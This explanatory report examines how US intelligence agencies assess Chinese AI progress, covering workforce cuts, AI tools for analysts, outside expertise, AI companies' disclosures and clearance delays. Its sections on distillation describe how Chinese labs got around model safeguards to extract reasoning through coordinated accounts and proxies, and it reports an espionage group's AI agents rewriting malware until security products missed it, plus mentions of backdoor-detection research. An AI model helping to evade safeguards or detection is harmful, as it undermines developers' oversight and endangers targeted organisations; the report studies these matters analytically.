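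The NSA's cuts were larger in number, at about 2,000 people by December 2025, according to Nextgov's *NSA has met 2,000-person workforce reduction goal, people familiar say* (2025). That is about 5 percent of the 39,000 civilian and military staff listed in a 2024 document. But the cuts fell on civilians, and The Record's *NSA to cut up to 2,000 civilian roles* put the target at 8 percent of them. Some left under an offer that kept paying them for a time after they stopped work. People with good job prospects elsewhere, such as machine-learning staff, have the most reason to accept such an offer, but the NSA hasn't disclosed which skills it lost.

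One publicly known loss is Vinh Nguyen, a senior NSA data scientist. In August 2025 Gabbard revoked the clearances of 37 current and former officials, including Nguyen, who also lost the job, according to Barnes and Haberman. WMAL's *NSA boss tried to save scientist from clearance purge* (2025) describes Nguyen as a recognised expert in AI and advanced mathematics and reports that the NSA's acting director appealed to Gabbard without success. One departure is little evidence of how much expertise the NSA has left, but it might deter recruits who have a choice of employers.

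The Washington Post reported in May 2025 that the administration planned to cut about 1,200 CIA posts over several years. The number cut so far is not public. The agency also dissolved its Transnational and Technology Mission Center in October 2025 and moved the work to other offices, according to The Record's *CIA director quietly elevated agency's cyber espionage division*. When the CIA created the center in 2021, CBS News' *CIA creates new mission centers focused on China and technology* reported that it would follow foreign technological development. The Record instead describes it as looking for technology the CIA could use.

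If CBS News is right in its emphasis, the CIA gave up an office whose head was responsible for foreign technology. The change might still have helped if the specialists joined the analysts who cover China. Technology reporting doubled, which suggests that the work continued, but the public record doesn't show whether the reports improved.

### Which skill is scarcest?

Officials at a conference in May 2024 complained about a lack of business knowledge rather than machine-learning expertise. The Washington Times (2024) quotes Casey Blackburn, who led ODNI's office for economic security and emerging technology, as saying that analysts were "very short" of business acumen. Beth Sanner, a former CIA official, said, "We literally do not have the talent pool," and gave mergers and acquisitions as an example. She recalled refusing an employee's request to take a business degree, and doubted that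 the agency could have kept the employee afterward.

Agencies also need people who know Chinese language and politics. Martijn Rasser, another former CIA officer, runs Datenna, a company that sells data on Chinese technology, and told the newspaper that its users don't need to know any Mandarin. But Datenna tracks 500,000 entities with some link to the Chinese military or defence research, and Rasser thinks American officials should narrow these to about 2,000. Choosing those 2,000 takes someone who understands Chinese institutions, whether that person works for the government or for Datenna.

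Others would improve analytic method first. Curlee and Feinberg think Directive 203 improved it only modestly. A machine-learning expert without analytic training can make elementary mistakes with sources.

DeepSeek offers a test, because the clues to its progress and costs are now well known.

| What an analyst needed to notice | Skill required |
|---|---|
| High-Flyer had bought 10,000 A100 chips | Following Chinese business |
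| The V3 report mentioned a model called R1 | Reading a technical paper in English |
| The $5.6 million left out research, salaries and chip purchases | Careful reading |
| The number of GPU-hours was plausible | Basic machine learning and arithmetic |
| Two estimates of DeepSeek's chips had one source | Analytic method |

None of these needed someone who had trained a frontier model. Epoch AI, an outside research group, checked the GPU-hours with a standard formula. Fist's requirement therefore seems too strict for everyday assessments, and an agency could probably teach a numerate analyst enough to make them. Experience training frontier models matters more for predicting what an unreleased model can do, or for judging whether a method that works on a small model would work on a large one.

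Machine learning is probably still the scarcest skill. Intelligence agencies have trained linguists and analysts for decades and can offer them careers, but a good machine-learning engineer has to give up far more to join. The shortage of business knowledge looks similar but easier to fix, because agencies can buy much of that knowledge from firms like Datenna. They may most need a few people who combine these skills, since a machine-learning expert who has never heard of High-Flyer and a China analyst who can't follow DeepSeek's V3 report would each miss something important.

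### Can AI tools fill the gap?

If experts are scarce, AI models might do some of their work. Just Security's *Harnessing the Transformative Potential of AI in Intelligence Analysis* argues that AI can help fill the gaps left by buyouts and early retirements, but warns against treating the models' outputs as black boxes.

Analysts' access to such tools has grown quickly. In July 2025 Ellis told The Washington Times that the CIA was bringing models onto its classified systems. Defense One reports that the agency had more than 300 AI projects that year and used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. The CIA plans to give analysts AI "coworkers" that will help draft key judgments, edit text and compare drafts with tradecraft standards. *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the NSA's head of cybersecurity expects AI to speed up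 tasks that now take days or weeks.

Agencies can also lose access to a company's models. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to lift restrictions on using its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company's products a supply-chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase them out. Anthropic has challenged the move in court. Ellis, who didn't name Anthropic, said that the CIA "cannot allow the whims of a single company" to limit its use of AI, and the agency is looking to use several suppliers. That protects it if it loses one, but analysts have to recheck their methods whenever they change models.

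A current frontier model could handle much of the DeepSeek exercise. It can read the V3 report, list the costs that the $5.6 million figure excludes and recalculate the training compute within minutes. It can also translate thousands of Chinese procurement notices, which would take a team of linguists months. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* adds that AI tools let an analyst record every step of the work, including rejected hypotheses and doubts about sources. A reviewer could then find the assumption that caused a mistaken judgment.

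The danger arises when there isn't enough evidence to answer a question. A model might produce a single figure for a data centre's training compute, with no margin of error, based on the assumption that the chips run at 40 percent of their maximum speed. The true share could be half that. An expert would ask where the 40 percent came from, but a newcomer might copy the result into a report.

Some familiar weaknesses of AI models are more serious in intelligence work. Part of an episode of the podcast Intel at the Edge covers hallucination (confident invention), whether analysts can cite AI as a source, and the difficulty of getting the same answer twice. Directive 203 requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, which they can't do if a model answers from its training data. That data also ends before the latest foreign releases, so somebody has to choose which documents to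 give the model. And if several agencies use the same model, they may all make the same mistake and take their agreement as confirmation.

An assessment's key judgments are its main conclusions, and drafting them is a large part of an analyst's thinking. Tools that draft them therefore do some of that thinking, although Ellis says they won't. Junior analysts also learn by writing bad drafts and having a senior colleague critique them, so an agency that automates the drafts may end up with fewer people able to correct them.

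No agency has published a trial comparing analysts' assessments of foreign AI with and without these tools. The tools would probably help most in an office that already has an expert, who could then cover many more companies. Without an expert, an office would get through more documents, but nobody there could tell which of the model's assumptions were wrong.

### Borrowed expertise

The agencies can draw on experts they don't employ, at private contractors, research laboratories and two bodies created to bring in outside technology. In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investment firm set up with CIA backing in 1999, invests in companies whose products might help the agencies. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) is ODNI's research agency.

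| Source | What it can provide | What it can't easily provide |
|---|---|---|
| Energy Department's national laboratories | Cleared scientists and very large computers | Recent experience of training frontier models |
| University laboratories | Specialists who keep publishing and teaching | Routine access to secret reporting |
| CIA Labs | Open research with academics and companies | Staff who can discuss classified evidence freely with their partners |
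| In-Q-Tel | Early knowledge of start-ups | A view inside Chinese developers |
| IARPA | New methods for difficult technical problems | An answer within days |
| Contractors | Extra people for a defined task | Long-term expertise inside the agency |

The national laboratories come closest to a ready reserve of machine-learning expertise. Contractors run most of them, so pay there is more flexible than in the civil service, and many of their scientists already hold clearances. The laboratories could run a large open-weight model on their own machines and compare the results with secret reporting. But those machines are also needed for weapons research and civilian science, so an urgent evaluation would have to compete for time on them.

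The NSA has built wider links with outside researchers than most agencies have. The National Academies describe how it uses outside research centres and university laboratories in Maryland and North Carolina. CIA Labs, founded in 2020, does unclassified research with academics and companies, and the CIA can then develop promising results in secret. Some managers worried that having cleared and uncleared people work closely together was a security risk. These partnerships also suit research better than assessment, since an outside partner who helps to invent a test won't necessarily learn what it revealed about a Chinese model.

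Ellis named In-Q-Tel among the organizations helping the CIA study different routes to artificial general intelligence. Before investing, a firm like In-Q-Tel can question a start-up's engineers and examine its accounts, which may reveal a new technique early. But DeepSeek is very unlikely to seek In-Q-Tel's money, and the largest American developers can raise billions elsewhere.

IARPA works on a longer timescale. Its advertisement for a deputy director on USAJOBS, the federal jobs site, describes high-risk research that brings in outside scientists. In 2019 it began TrojAI, a program to find ways to detect hidden backdoors in AI models, which ordinary tests can't rule out. Such research could give future analysts better tools, but it wouldn't have helped anyone explain R1 to the White House in January 2025.

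Contractors are sometimes faster, but the science managers whom the National Academies interviewed often found research contracts too slow and complicated, especially for firms new to government work. CAISI and UK AISI published their first results on Kimi K3 within seven days of its release, before many agencies could have signed a contract. Contractors, like national laboratories, have also seldom trained frontier models, so an agency that wants to know whether a method still works at 10²⁶ operations has to ask a company that has tried it.

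## What do agencies learn from AI companies, and can they rely on it?

A company that trains frontier models can often tell an analyst whether a new method will work at a larger scale, because its engineers have probably tried something like it. When a Chinese developer publishes a technique, researchers at a rival company can test how hard it is to reproduce. OpenAI's 2024 estimate of its lead drew on this kind of knowledge and was about right on timing.

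AI companies also log who queries their models, what they ask, how they pay and which internet addresses they use. A chipmaker knows who orders its chips, though often not who ends up with them. In 2025 the House select committee on China found that Singapore had overtaken China as a source of Nvidia's revenue, yet chips shipped to Singapore made up less than 2 percent of that revenue. Nvidia's public accounts don't show where the other chips went. The order books of Nvidia and the server makers it supplies would let an analyst trace them at least one step further.

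Companies mostly decide for themselves how much of this to share and when, as Helen Toner pointed out in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). Toner leads the Georgetown center that counted China's military AI contracts, and she sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023.

### The distillation accusations

The biggest company disclosures of 2025–26 concern distillation. In April 2025 the House select committee concluded it was "highly likely" that DeepSeek had unlawfully used distillation to copy American models. The committee relied on meetings with American executives and on a letter from OpenAI, which the committee kept on file and quoted in part. OpenAI told the committee that DeepSeek employees had got around its safeguards to extract its models' reasoning, and had used its models to grade answers and filter training data. OpenAI also found that R1's phrasing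 and reasoning resembled those of its own models.

Outsiders can test whether R1's answers resemble ChatGPT's, because DeepSeek published R1's weights. But R1 might also have picked up the style from ChatGPT answers posted online. The claims about employees are more damaging, and outsiders can't verify them without OpenAI's logs.

OpenAI sent the committee another memo in February 2026, warning that DeepSeek was using "new, obfuscated methods" to avoid detection (Taipei Times 2026, carrying a Bloomberg report). Later that month, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which gave much more detail. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave larger numbers and reported campaigns by seven Chinese labs since the first disclosure. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance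 and weapons* gives the later Moonshot figure.

| Developer | Disclosed | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic described |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | Over 150,000 | Accounts with shared payment methods and synchronised traffic, traced to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | February | Over 3.4 million | Request data that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | February | Over 13 million | Activity that fitted the company's public product plans |
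| Moonshot | September | Over 23 million | Customers' requests to Kimi that Moonshot secretly passed to Claude |
| Alibaba | September | Over 151 million | A fixed prompt that made Claude write out its reasoning |

To detect distillation, investigators first look for patterns across many queries, because a single query looks harmless. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst. Anyone might write that, but few customers would send tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Investigators then compare internet addresses, payment details and other data attached to the requests to work out who controls the accounts. In some cases, other companies had seen the same people on their own systems.

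Attribution is harder when a developer uses a proxy service, which resells access to American models. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. Some of the accounts that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so an investigator who attributed all the accounts' requests to one company would have overcounted that company's requests.

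The MiniMax case is the most interesting for an intelligence agency because Anthropic noticed the campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. An analyst with that information would have known that a Chinese model was coming and which skills its developer was trying to improve. As far as the public record shows, the US government had no such warning about R1.

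DeepSeek, the best known of the three developers that Anthropic named in February, accounted for less than 1 percent of the exchanges. On 30 September Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, reported that OpenAI, too, had accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation.

### How much of China's progress does distillation explain?

The American government has largely accepted the companies' account. In an April memo, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused entities "principally based in China" of industrial-scale distillation, according to PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (2026). In September the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*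 (2026), that names six developers and calls distillation the "core" of their AI strategy, "not merely a supplement".

Toner told the Senate in April that there was strong evidence of distillation, but that it was unlikely to be the only or even the main reason Chinese developers kept up. Toner thinks their scientists are innovative. People can also steal a company's secrets in ways that would not show up in its chatbot's logs. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages, and in January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing confidential files, many of them about AI chips.

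If Claude's answers to Alibaba averaged 1,000 tokens, 151 million exchanges would produce 151 billion tokens, about 1 percent of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek used for V3's main training. Even if the answers were several times longer, they couldn't replace that stage. They could still matter a great deal in later training, which needs far less data. Anthropic reports that in its own experiments distillation brought significant gains with fewer exchanges than the Chinese campaigns collected. So distillation might fairly be called "core" to how some developers teach reasoning, but not to how they build a model as a whole.

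Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, reports that Zhang Yiming, the founder of TikTok's owner ByteDance, barred the company's researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result. If that is true, an analyst could compare ByteDance's models with those of Chinese developers that distilled. A small difference would suggest that distillation matters less than the advisory claims. The comparison would be rough, since ByteDance also differs from the others in money, chips and staff.

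China rejects the accusations. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) quotes a Commerce Ministry spokesperson who called them groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the dispute as a new round of technology controls, driven by American unease about China's open-source models. The charge of double standards has some force, since Anthropic itself had to settle a copyright case brought by writers, a contrast Fortune (2026) drew when covering the February accusations. But none of this answers the specific claims about accounts and employees.

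The public evidence better supports Toner's position. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which argues for sanctions on the Chinese labs, concedes that the public record doesn't show how central distillation is to any one developer, and that the debate has rested on disclosures by the companies that distillation harms. The NSA may have secret evidence for its stronger claim that distillation is the core of the strategy. The advisory's summary gives no probability for that claim, though it calls the Chinese government's awareness of the campaigns "likely".

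### What company logs reveal about foreign governments

The same logs can show what a state is doing with AI. Anthropic's September report describes a Russian-speaking espionage group that used Claude against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group stole the software kit for a military drone's vision system and spent several days working out its design. Its AI agents also checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rewrote the malware until it went undetected. An analyst could learn from this how far the group had automated its hacking and what it wanted to know about drones.

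In another case, a researcher in a state-backed program to redesign toxins used Claude to help write quarterly progress reports. The researcher told Claude to keep the descriptions vague, but Anthropic could still see what the work involved. An intelligence officer might spend years trying to recruit someone with access to such reports. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to adversaries' state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

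Usage can also be indirect evidence of the capability gap. Alibaba's engineers used Claude to help build the systems they use to develop their own models. A company with good coding models of its own would be unlikely to use Claude for this unless it thought Claude was better.

But Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they are weak evidence of what is typical. A military laboratory that runs DeepSeek on its own computers leaves no trace in an American company's logs. If Chinese models keep improving, American companies will probably see less of what the Chinese state does with AI, and agencies could mistake a fall in suspicious traffic for restraint.

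### What the informants want

Most of the companies that know something useful also want something from the government.

| Informant | What it wants | How this could tilt its claims |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Tighter chip controls and action against distillation | It may overstate how far Chinese developers depend on American models and chips |
| OpenAI | Public support for building more computing power | It may make the American lead sound fragile |
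| Nvidia | Freedom to sell more chips to China | It may play down smuggling and call the controls futile |
| Research and data firms | Government and corporate customers | They may exaggerate what is hidden, and how well their data reveals it |
| Chinese developers | A reputation for cheap, original work | They may leave out copying and restricted chips |

Anthropic is open about its interest in export controls. In its February disclosure, it argues that people wrongly take Chinese progress as proof that the controls have failed, when much of that progress depends on distillation. It adds that distillation at scale requires advanced chips, which strengthens the case for controls. The argument is convenient for Anthropic, because it lets the company cite good Chinese models as a reason to keep the policy meant to prevent them. The point about chips is only partly right, because a developer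 needs chips to train on Claude's answers but can collect those answers with very few.

Anthropic later warned lawmakers in a letter about Alibaba that such campaigns turn American investment into a "massive subsidy" for the country's competitors, according to Lawfare. OpenAI has urged congressional leaders to treat computing power as a matter of national security, saying that the American lead "cannot be taken for granted". Companies have reason to describe the race as close when they want help from Congress and to claim a large lead when they talk to investors. Analysts should therefore compare what the same executives tell each audience.

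The select committee's DeepSeek report shows how such claims can enter an official document. It opens by quoting an unnamed American AI executive who put the lead at "closer to three months", when public estimates ranged from about six to ten months. Readers can't judge the executive's motives without knowing which company the person worked for. The committee also took its count of DeepSeek's chips from SemiAnalysis, the source behind Amodei's figure. Its total was 60,000 rather than Amodei's 50,000 because it included the older A100s.

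### How an analyst can check a company's claim

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all reported distillation by Chinese companies. Agencies can usefully check one company's claims against its rivals', but all three lose business to cheap Chinese models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among disinterested sources.

Statements that embarrass a company deserve more weight, because it has little to gain from inventing them. Anthropic, for example, admits that some attempts to extract Claude's reasoning got past its defences and that its biological safeguards did little to impede the toxin research.

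Raw logs would help agencies more than the summaries AI companies publish. In a letter to lawmakers, Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges by Alibaba between 22 April and 5 June, or about 640,000 a day. In its September report, it counted 151 million between May and July. For both to be right, at least 122 million exchanges must have taken place in the 56 days after 5 June, or about 2.2 million a day. That is possible, since Anthropic reports a peak of nearly 3 million a day. Either the traffic more than tripled or Anthropic later attributed more of it to Alibaba. The account figures are also hard to reconcile, since the letter gives more than 25,000, while the September report describes one pool of nearly 5,000 and another of unstated size. An analyst with the logs could quickly resolve both discrepancies.

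Companies are reluctant to hand over such records. In August 2026 Representative Greg Casar asked OpenAI for logs of security incidents involving its own models. The follow-up letter published by Rep. Casar's office (2026) calls OpenAI's reply "insufficient" because it did not include the logs. Logs can contain trade secrets and customers' data, so a company may have both good and bad reasons to refuse.

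Independent tests can settle some questions without the logs. To check Anthropic's claim about how powerful distillation is, CAISI could train a small open-weight model on a sample of Claude's answers and measure how much the model improved. The Moonshot accusation also supports CAISI's preference for running downloaded weights on its own servers. If Moonshot passed some requests for Kimi to Claude, anyone who tested Kimi through Moonshot's service could have been scoring an American model by mistake.

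### Why agencies can't simply ask

The Cipher Brief's article on DeepSeek says that intelligence experts must clear "onerous bureaucratic hurdles" before contacting American companies, because the agencies treat the contact as foreign intelligence collection. The article argues for looser rules and gives no example of these hurdles, but the restrictions are real and have a history.

For about 30 years after the Second World War, the big American telegraph companies gave the NSA and its predecessors copies of international telegrams without a warrant. The companies did this voluntarily, but their customers lost privacy as a result. Congress exposed the practice in 1975. Executive Order 12333, which has governed intelligence work since 1981, counts most companies incorporated in the United States as "United States persons". Agencies may collect information about them only under procedures that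 the attorney general has approved. A company can consent to share information about itself, but its customers may not have agreed to share theirs.

AI companies' logs are more sensitive than telegrams, since people discuss their health, work and marriages with chatbots. Even the logs of a Chinese distillation campaign contain other people's private information. Anthropic found that DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot had fed their own users' conversations into Claude, including names, email addresses and company data. Many of these conversations came through services popular in the United States and Europe, so an NSA analyst who obtained the raw logs might be reading Americans' private messages. Anthropic could remove personal details first, but that might also remove details that identify the culprit.

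The case for looser rules is strongest for technical conversations. If an analyst asks an engineer how hard a training method is to copy, nobody's privacy is at stake, and a long review achieves little. The case is weaker for bulk access to logs, which does raise privacy concerns. A proposed NSA pilot would give companies a regular channel for sharing information, though the agency still couldn't share classified information with employees who lack security clearances.

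Antitrust law also hinders sharing between the companies. Just Security reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have shared some information on distillation through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but that uncertainty about what competitors may exchange has limited this. The limited sharing makes it harder to spot a proxy network that spreads its traffic over several providers. A government agency could combine separate reports from each company.

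### When politics gets in the way

Cooperation also depends on how well the company and the government get along. Before the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in early 2026, Senator Mark Warner accused the department of trying to "bully" a company that had already been very useful to the intelligence community (Sen. Mark Warner's office, *Warner Raises Alarm Over Defense Dept Pressure on Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic stayed in contact with the government despite the court case over that label, and in December it was still taking its most sensitive findings to officials first.

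On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which sets up a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to AI models. The NSA decides which models are powerful enough to qualify. Tom's Hardware reports that a draft gave the government 90 days with a model, compared with 30 in the final version. According to CIO Dive, Trump had scrapped an earlier version two weeks before, after companies objected. The text of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), rules out mandatory licensing and requires officials to protect developers' secrets. Companies can also benefit, because the order lets the government share its assessments with them.

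The order's 30-day period comes before the date a developer plans to give a model to outside partners, so it doesn't apply to a model the company keeps for its own research. The company may still volunteer that model, but the government can't insist, and this gap matters for judging what AI can do. The classified benchmark also covers only cyber abilities.

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department compelled Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees in the United States, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The department lifted the last restrictions on 30 June, after 18 days. In a letter included in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Sen. Mark Warner's office, five Democratic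 senators complained that officials had cited an undisclosed security concern and later described it as a narrow finding about a way around the models' safeguards. In August the senators were still asking which agencies were responsible for such decisions and whether outside experts could take part.

The department may have had good reasons, but the episode could make companies less candid. An executive who finds a dangerous ability in a new model now has to consider that reporting it to the government might lead to the product being taken off the market.

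### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI did come forward with such a finding. In *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), published on 5 December, they announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both had been testing unreleased models and told the US government before the public. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They don't expect an immediate threat to the public, but they have brought forward their own move to newer encryption standards to the first half of 2027.

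The NSA has some of the world's best codebreakers, but it still had something to learn from two private companies. It may have known of the weaknesses already and kept quiet, but The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the Americans had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. On 2 December the NSA urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the newer standards. The New York Times reported that the agency had also asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team that would coordinate with it, though the joint statement announced no pause.

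This claim was much easier to check than the distillation accusations. A mathematician who sees the weakness can confirm it without trusting the company or reading its logs, and two competitors had found such weaknesses independently. The companies' interests therefore matter less, even though the news also advertised how powerful their models were.

Analysts of foreign AI next need to judge how soon a Chinese developer could do the same. Published estimates put Chinese open-weight models about four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, which suggests that it could happen during 2027. But those estimates compare released models, and hacking tests may be a poor guide to mathematical research. A better forecast would need to account for how much computing power and expert guidance the discoveries took, which Anthropic and OpenAI know but haven't published.

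## Why is it hard to show secret evidence to outside AI experts?

An analyst needs a good deal of permission to show a secret report to someone at Anthropic or OpenAI, though neither company needed permission to tell the government about its cryptography findings. Suppose an informant says that a Chinese developer has found a cheaper way to train models, and the analyst knows of a professor who works on that problem. By the time the analyst gets the professor's opinion of the report, the developer could easily have released a model trained that way.

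### From an invitation to a secure room

A professor can't apply for a clearance alone. An agency, or a company that already does classified work, has to sponsor the application and show that the job requires it. Jones's *DCSA Processing Times* quotes a federal rule that limits contractors to clearing the minimum number of people they need and forbids "a cache of cleared employees". A contractor therefore can't keep cleared machine-learning experts in reserve in case another foreign lab like DeepSeek needs to be assessed.

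The professor then fills in a long questionnaire about past addresses, jobs, relatives, money and foreign travel. Investigators check the answers against records and interview people who know the professor. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Pentagon, carries out about 95 percent of these investigations, but several intelligence agencies do their own. In the next step, called adjudication, an official reads the file and decides whether to trust the professor.

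A clearance makes the professor eligible to see secrets up to a certain level, but doesn't give access to any particular one. The agency that owns the report must also agree that the professor needs to know its contents. Reports from the most sensitive sources belong to compartments, each with its own list of approved readers, and whoever controls the compartment decides whether to add a name. According to Jones, there is no published figure for how long those decisions take.

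A professor who is shown a secret report on a foreign AI developer has to read it in a secure room, without a phone or laptop, and leave any notes there. The professor can't test the developer's method on the university's computers unless the agency first removes whatever makes it secret. Some universities don't want secret work on campus. The University of California, Berkeley, does none, according to the National Academies' *Leveraging Expertise from the Full U.S. S&T Ecosystem*, so a Berkeley professor would have to do it somewhere else.

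Experts given access to compartmented intelligence must submit related writing for government review for the rest of their lives. If a professor is shown a secret report on cheaper AI training, their next paper may well be on the same subject. A rival could publish first while the government reviews the draft, and if the reviewers cut a paragraph, the professor can't tell the co-authors why.

### How long it takes

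The official figures vary widely because they measure different things. The *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting, covers the whole government. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site, reports DCSA's figures for employees of defence contractors, whose position is probably closer to an outside expert's.

| What the figure covers | Top Secret tier | Secret tier |
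|---|---|---|
| Whole process, all agencies, fastest 90% of cases (January–March 2026) | 148 days | 85 days |
| Official target for the whole process | 75 days | 40 days |
| DCSA investigation only, all cases (April–June 2026) | 82 days | 57 days |
| Whole process, defence contractors, all cases (latest figures) | 243 days | 197 days |

The 243 days for a contractor's Top Secret clearance consist of 20 for paperwork, 97 for the investigation and 126 for adjudication. At that speed, if an agency had nominated a professor on the day R1 came out, the professor would have received a clearance around 20 September 2025. Any decision on access to a compartment would have taken additional time.

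Some people can start much sooner. The council reports that a preliminary decision, which lets a new recruit begin work, takes about 24 days in the higher tier. Its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) estimates that about 80 percent of workers don't have to wait for a final decision. But a preliminary decision doesn't settle access to compartments, so the professor might start work and still be unable to read the classified report.

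Moving someone who already holds a clearance to a new post within the Pentagon takes only about two days. So an agency in a hurry has a strong reason to choose a cleared contractor over an uncleared expert who has trained a frontier model.

There is reason to doubt these numbers. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), an audit by Congress's watchdog, examined 305 statistics from seven agencies for one quarter of 2024 and found 63 percent of them inaccurate or incomplete. Of the 42 that measured time, 36 were wrong. GAO didn't choose the seven agencies as a representative sample, so 63 percent isn't an error rate for the whole government, but one of the mistakes affected nearly every agency. To average the fastest 90 percent of cases, DCSA should have dropped only the slowest tenth overall. It also dropped the slowest cases in each phase, which made the process look faster than it was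 from 2020 to 2024. For one agency, the first phase averaged 36 days but was reported as 28.

DCSA says it has corrected the method for figures from fiscal year 2025 onwards, but some figures still look odd. The 148 days for early 2026 exactly matches the council's projection from a quarter earlier, so either the forecast was very accurate or the projection was never replaced with the actual figure. For the following quarter, DCSA's backlog is 121,000 cases in the main report but over 152,000 in its supplement.

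The improvement may well be real, since the higher tier averaged 205 days only a quarter before. But the intelligence agencies that run their own investigations are the most likely to sponsor an AI expert, and their inspector general found in 2023 that several organisations didn't record processing times accurately. Outsiders don't know how long the CIA would take to clear a machine-learning professor. In 2022 the National Academies put the usual wait for a clearance at 18 months or more.

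### Foreign birth, family and colleagues

Only American citizens can hold a full clearance. An executive order from 1995 lets an agency with a compelling reason give a foreign expert limited access, but only to information that the United States would release to that expert's country. This effectively bars an analyst from showing secret evidence about a Chinese developer to an expert who is a Chinese citizen.

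Naturalised citizens are eligible, but face harder questions. All agencies use the criteria in ODNI's *SEAD 4*. Its Guideline B, on foreign influence, treats foreign contacts and "business, financial, and property interests" as possible concerns, as quoted in *Understanding Guideline B*. Henderson (2019) writes that the guideline particularly affects naturalised citizens, the children of immigrants, and people who live with a foreigner or have close and continuing foreign contacts. None of these circumstances rules an applicant out. Adjudicators consider which country is involved, how close the ties are and how firmly the person is settled in the United States, and they resolve any remaining doubt against the applicant.

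In AI, these rules affect an unusually large share of the best people. The think tank MacroPolo traced the careers of researchers whose papers were accepted in 2022 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Among the strongest of those working in the United States, 38 percent had earned their first degrees in China and 37 percent in the United States. A first degree is only a rough guide to birthplace and doesn't show present citizenship, so these figures don't show how many would be refused. But they suggest that the best person to judge a Chinese training method will often have parents, classmates or former students in China.

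Working with Chinese colleagues raises similar questions even for US-born researchers. A joint paper is rarely a problem by itself, but applicants will have to explain a long friendship, a visiting post in Beijing or a Chinese research grant. After approval, ODNI's *SEAD 3* requires people with access to keep reporting certain contacts and activities, including foreign travel.

Security officers have good reasons to ask about an expert's ties to China. A 2017 Chinese law requires citizens and organisations to support the state's intelligence work, and officials can put pressure on relatives who still live there. Yet experts with such ties are often the ones an analyst would most like to consult. Someone who studied with DeepSeek's engineers may know how they think and which results they would exaggerate or keep to themselves.

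### What an analyst may ask without a clearance

Official policy encourages analysts to consult people who have no clearance. ODNI's *Analytic Outreach* (Intelligence Community Directive 205, 2013) calls such consultation "an essential intelligence activity". The experts may be American or foreign, and agencies may pay them. Analysts must identify and cite these experts' contributions in their finished reports.

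Only people with the right clearance may see "classified or sensitive information". Agencies must also manage the risk that a foreign intelligence service will exploit an analyst's contact with an outside expert. Analysts must coordinate before approaching anyone abroad or anyone who isn't a "U.S. person". That term includes permanent residents, so an analyst could contact a Chinese professor with a green card more easily than a Chinese doctoral student on a visa.

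The directive doesn't define "sensitive", but the version it replaced, ODNI's *Analytic Outreach* (2008), was more explicit. It barred analysts from discussing sources and methods, gaps in what the agencies can collect, and any judgment derived from sensitive collection. Under that last rule, an analyst whose judgment came from such collection couldn't tell the professor "we think this developer is ahead of schedule", even without saying how the agency knew.

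An analyst can give away as much by asking a question as by making a statement. If an analyst asks a professor whether anyone could train a large model across two particular cities, the professor learns that the agency has heard of such a project. Asking what chips a company owns suggests that the agency doesn't know. Even a vague question about an obscure start-up reveals that someone in Washington is interested in it, and the 2008 directive required analysts to say who they worked for. A Chinese intelligence officer who collected the questions put to 20 professors in one month could work out much of what the agency is interested in.

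When the first version appeared, the Federation of American Scientists' *DNI Tells Analysts to Establish Broader Outside Ties* (2008) argued that because agencies treat almost everything as classified or sensitive, analysts have little left to discuss with uncleared experts. It also doubted that anyone could build a "trusted relationship" in which only one side shares information.

### Why the agencies are cautious

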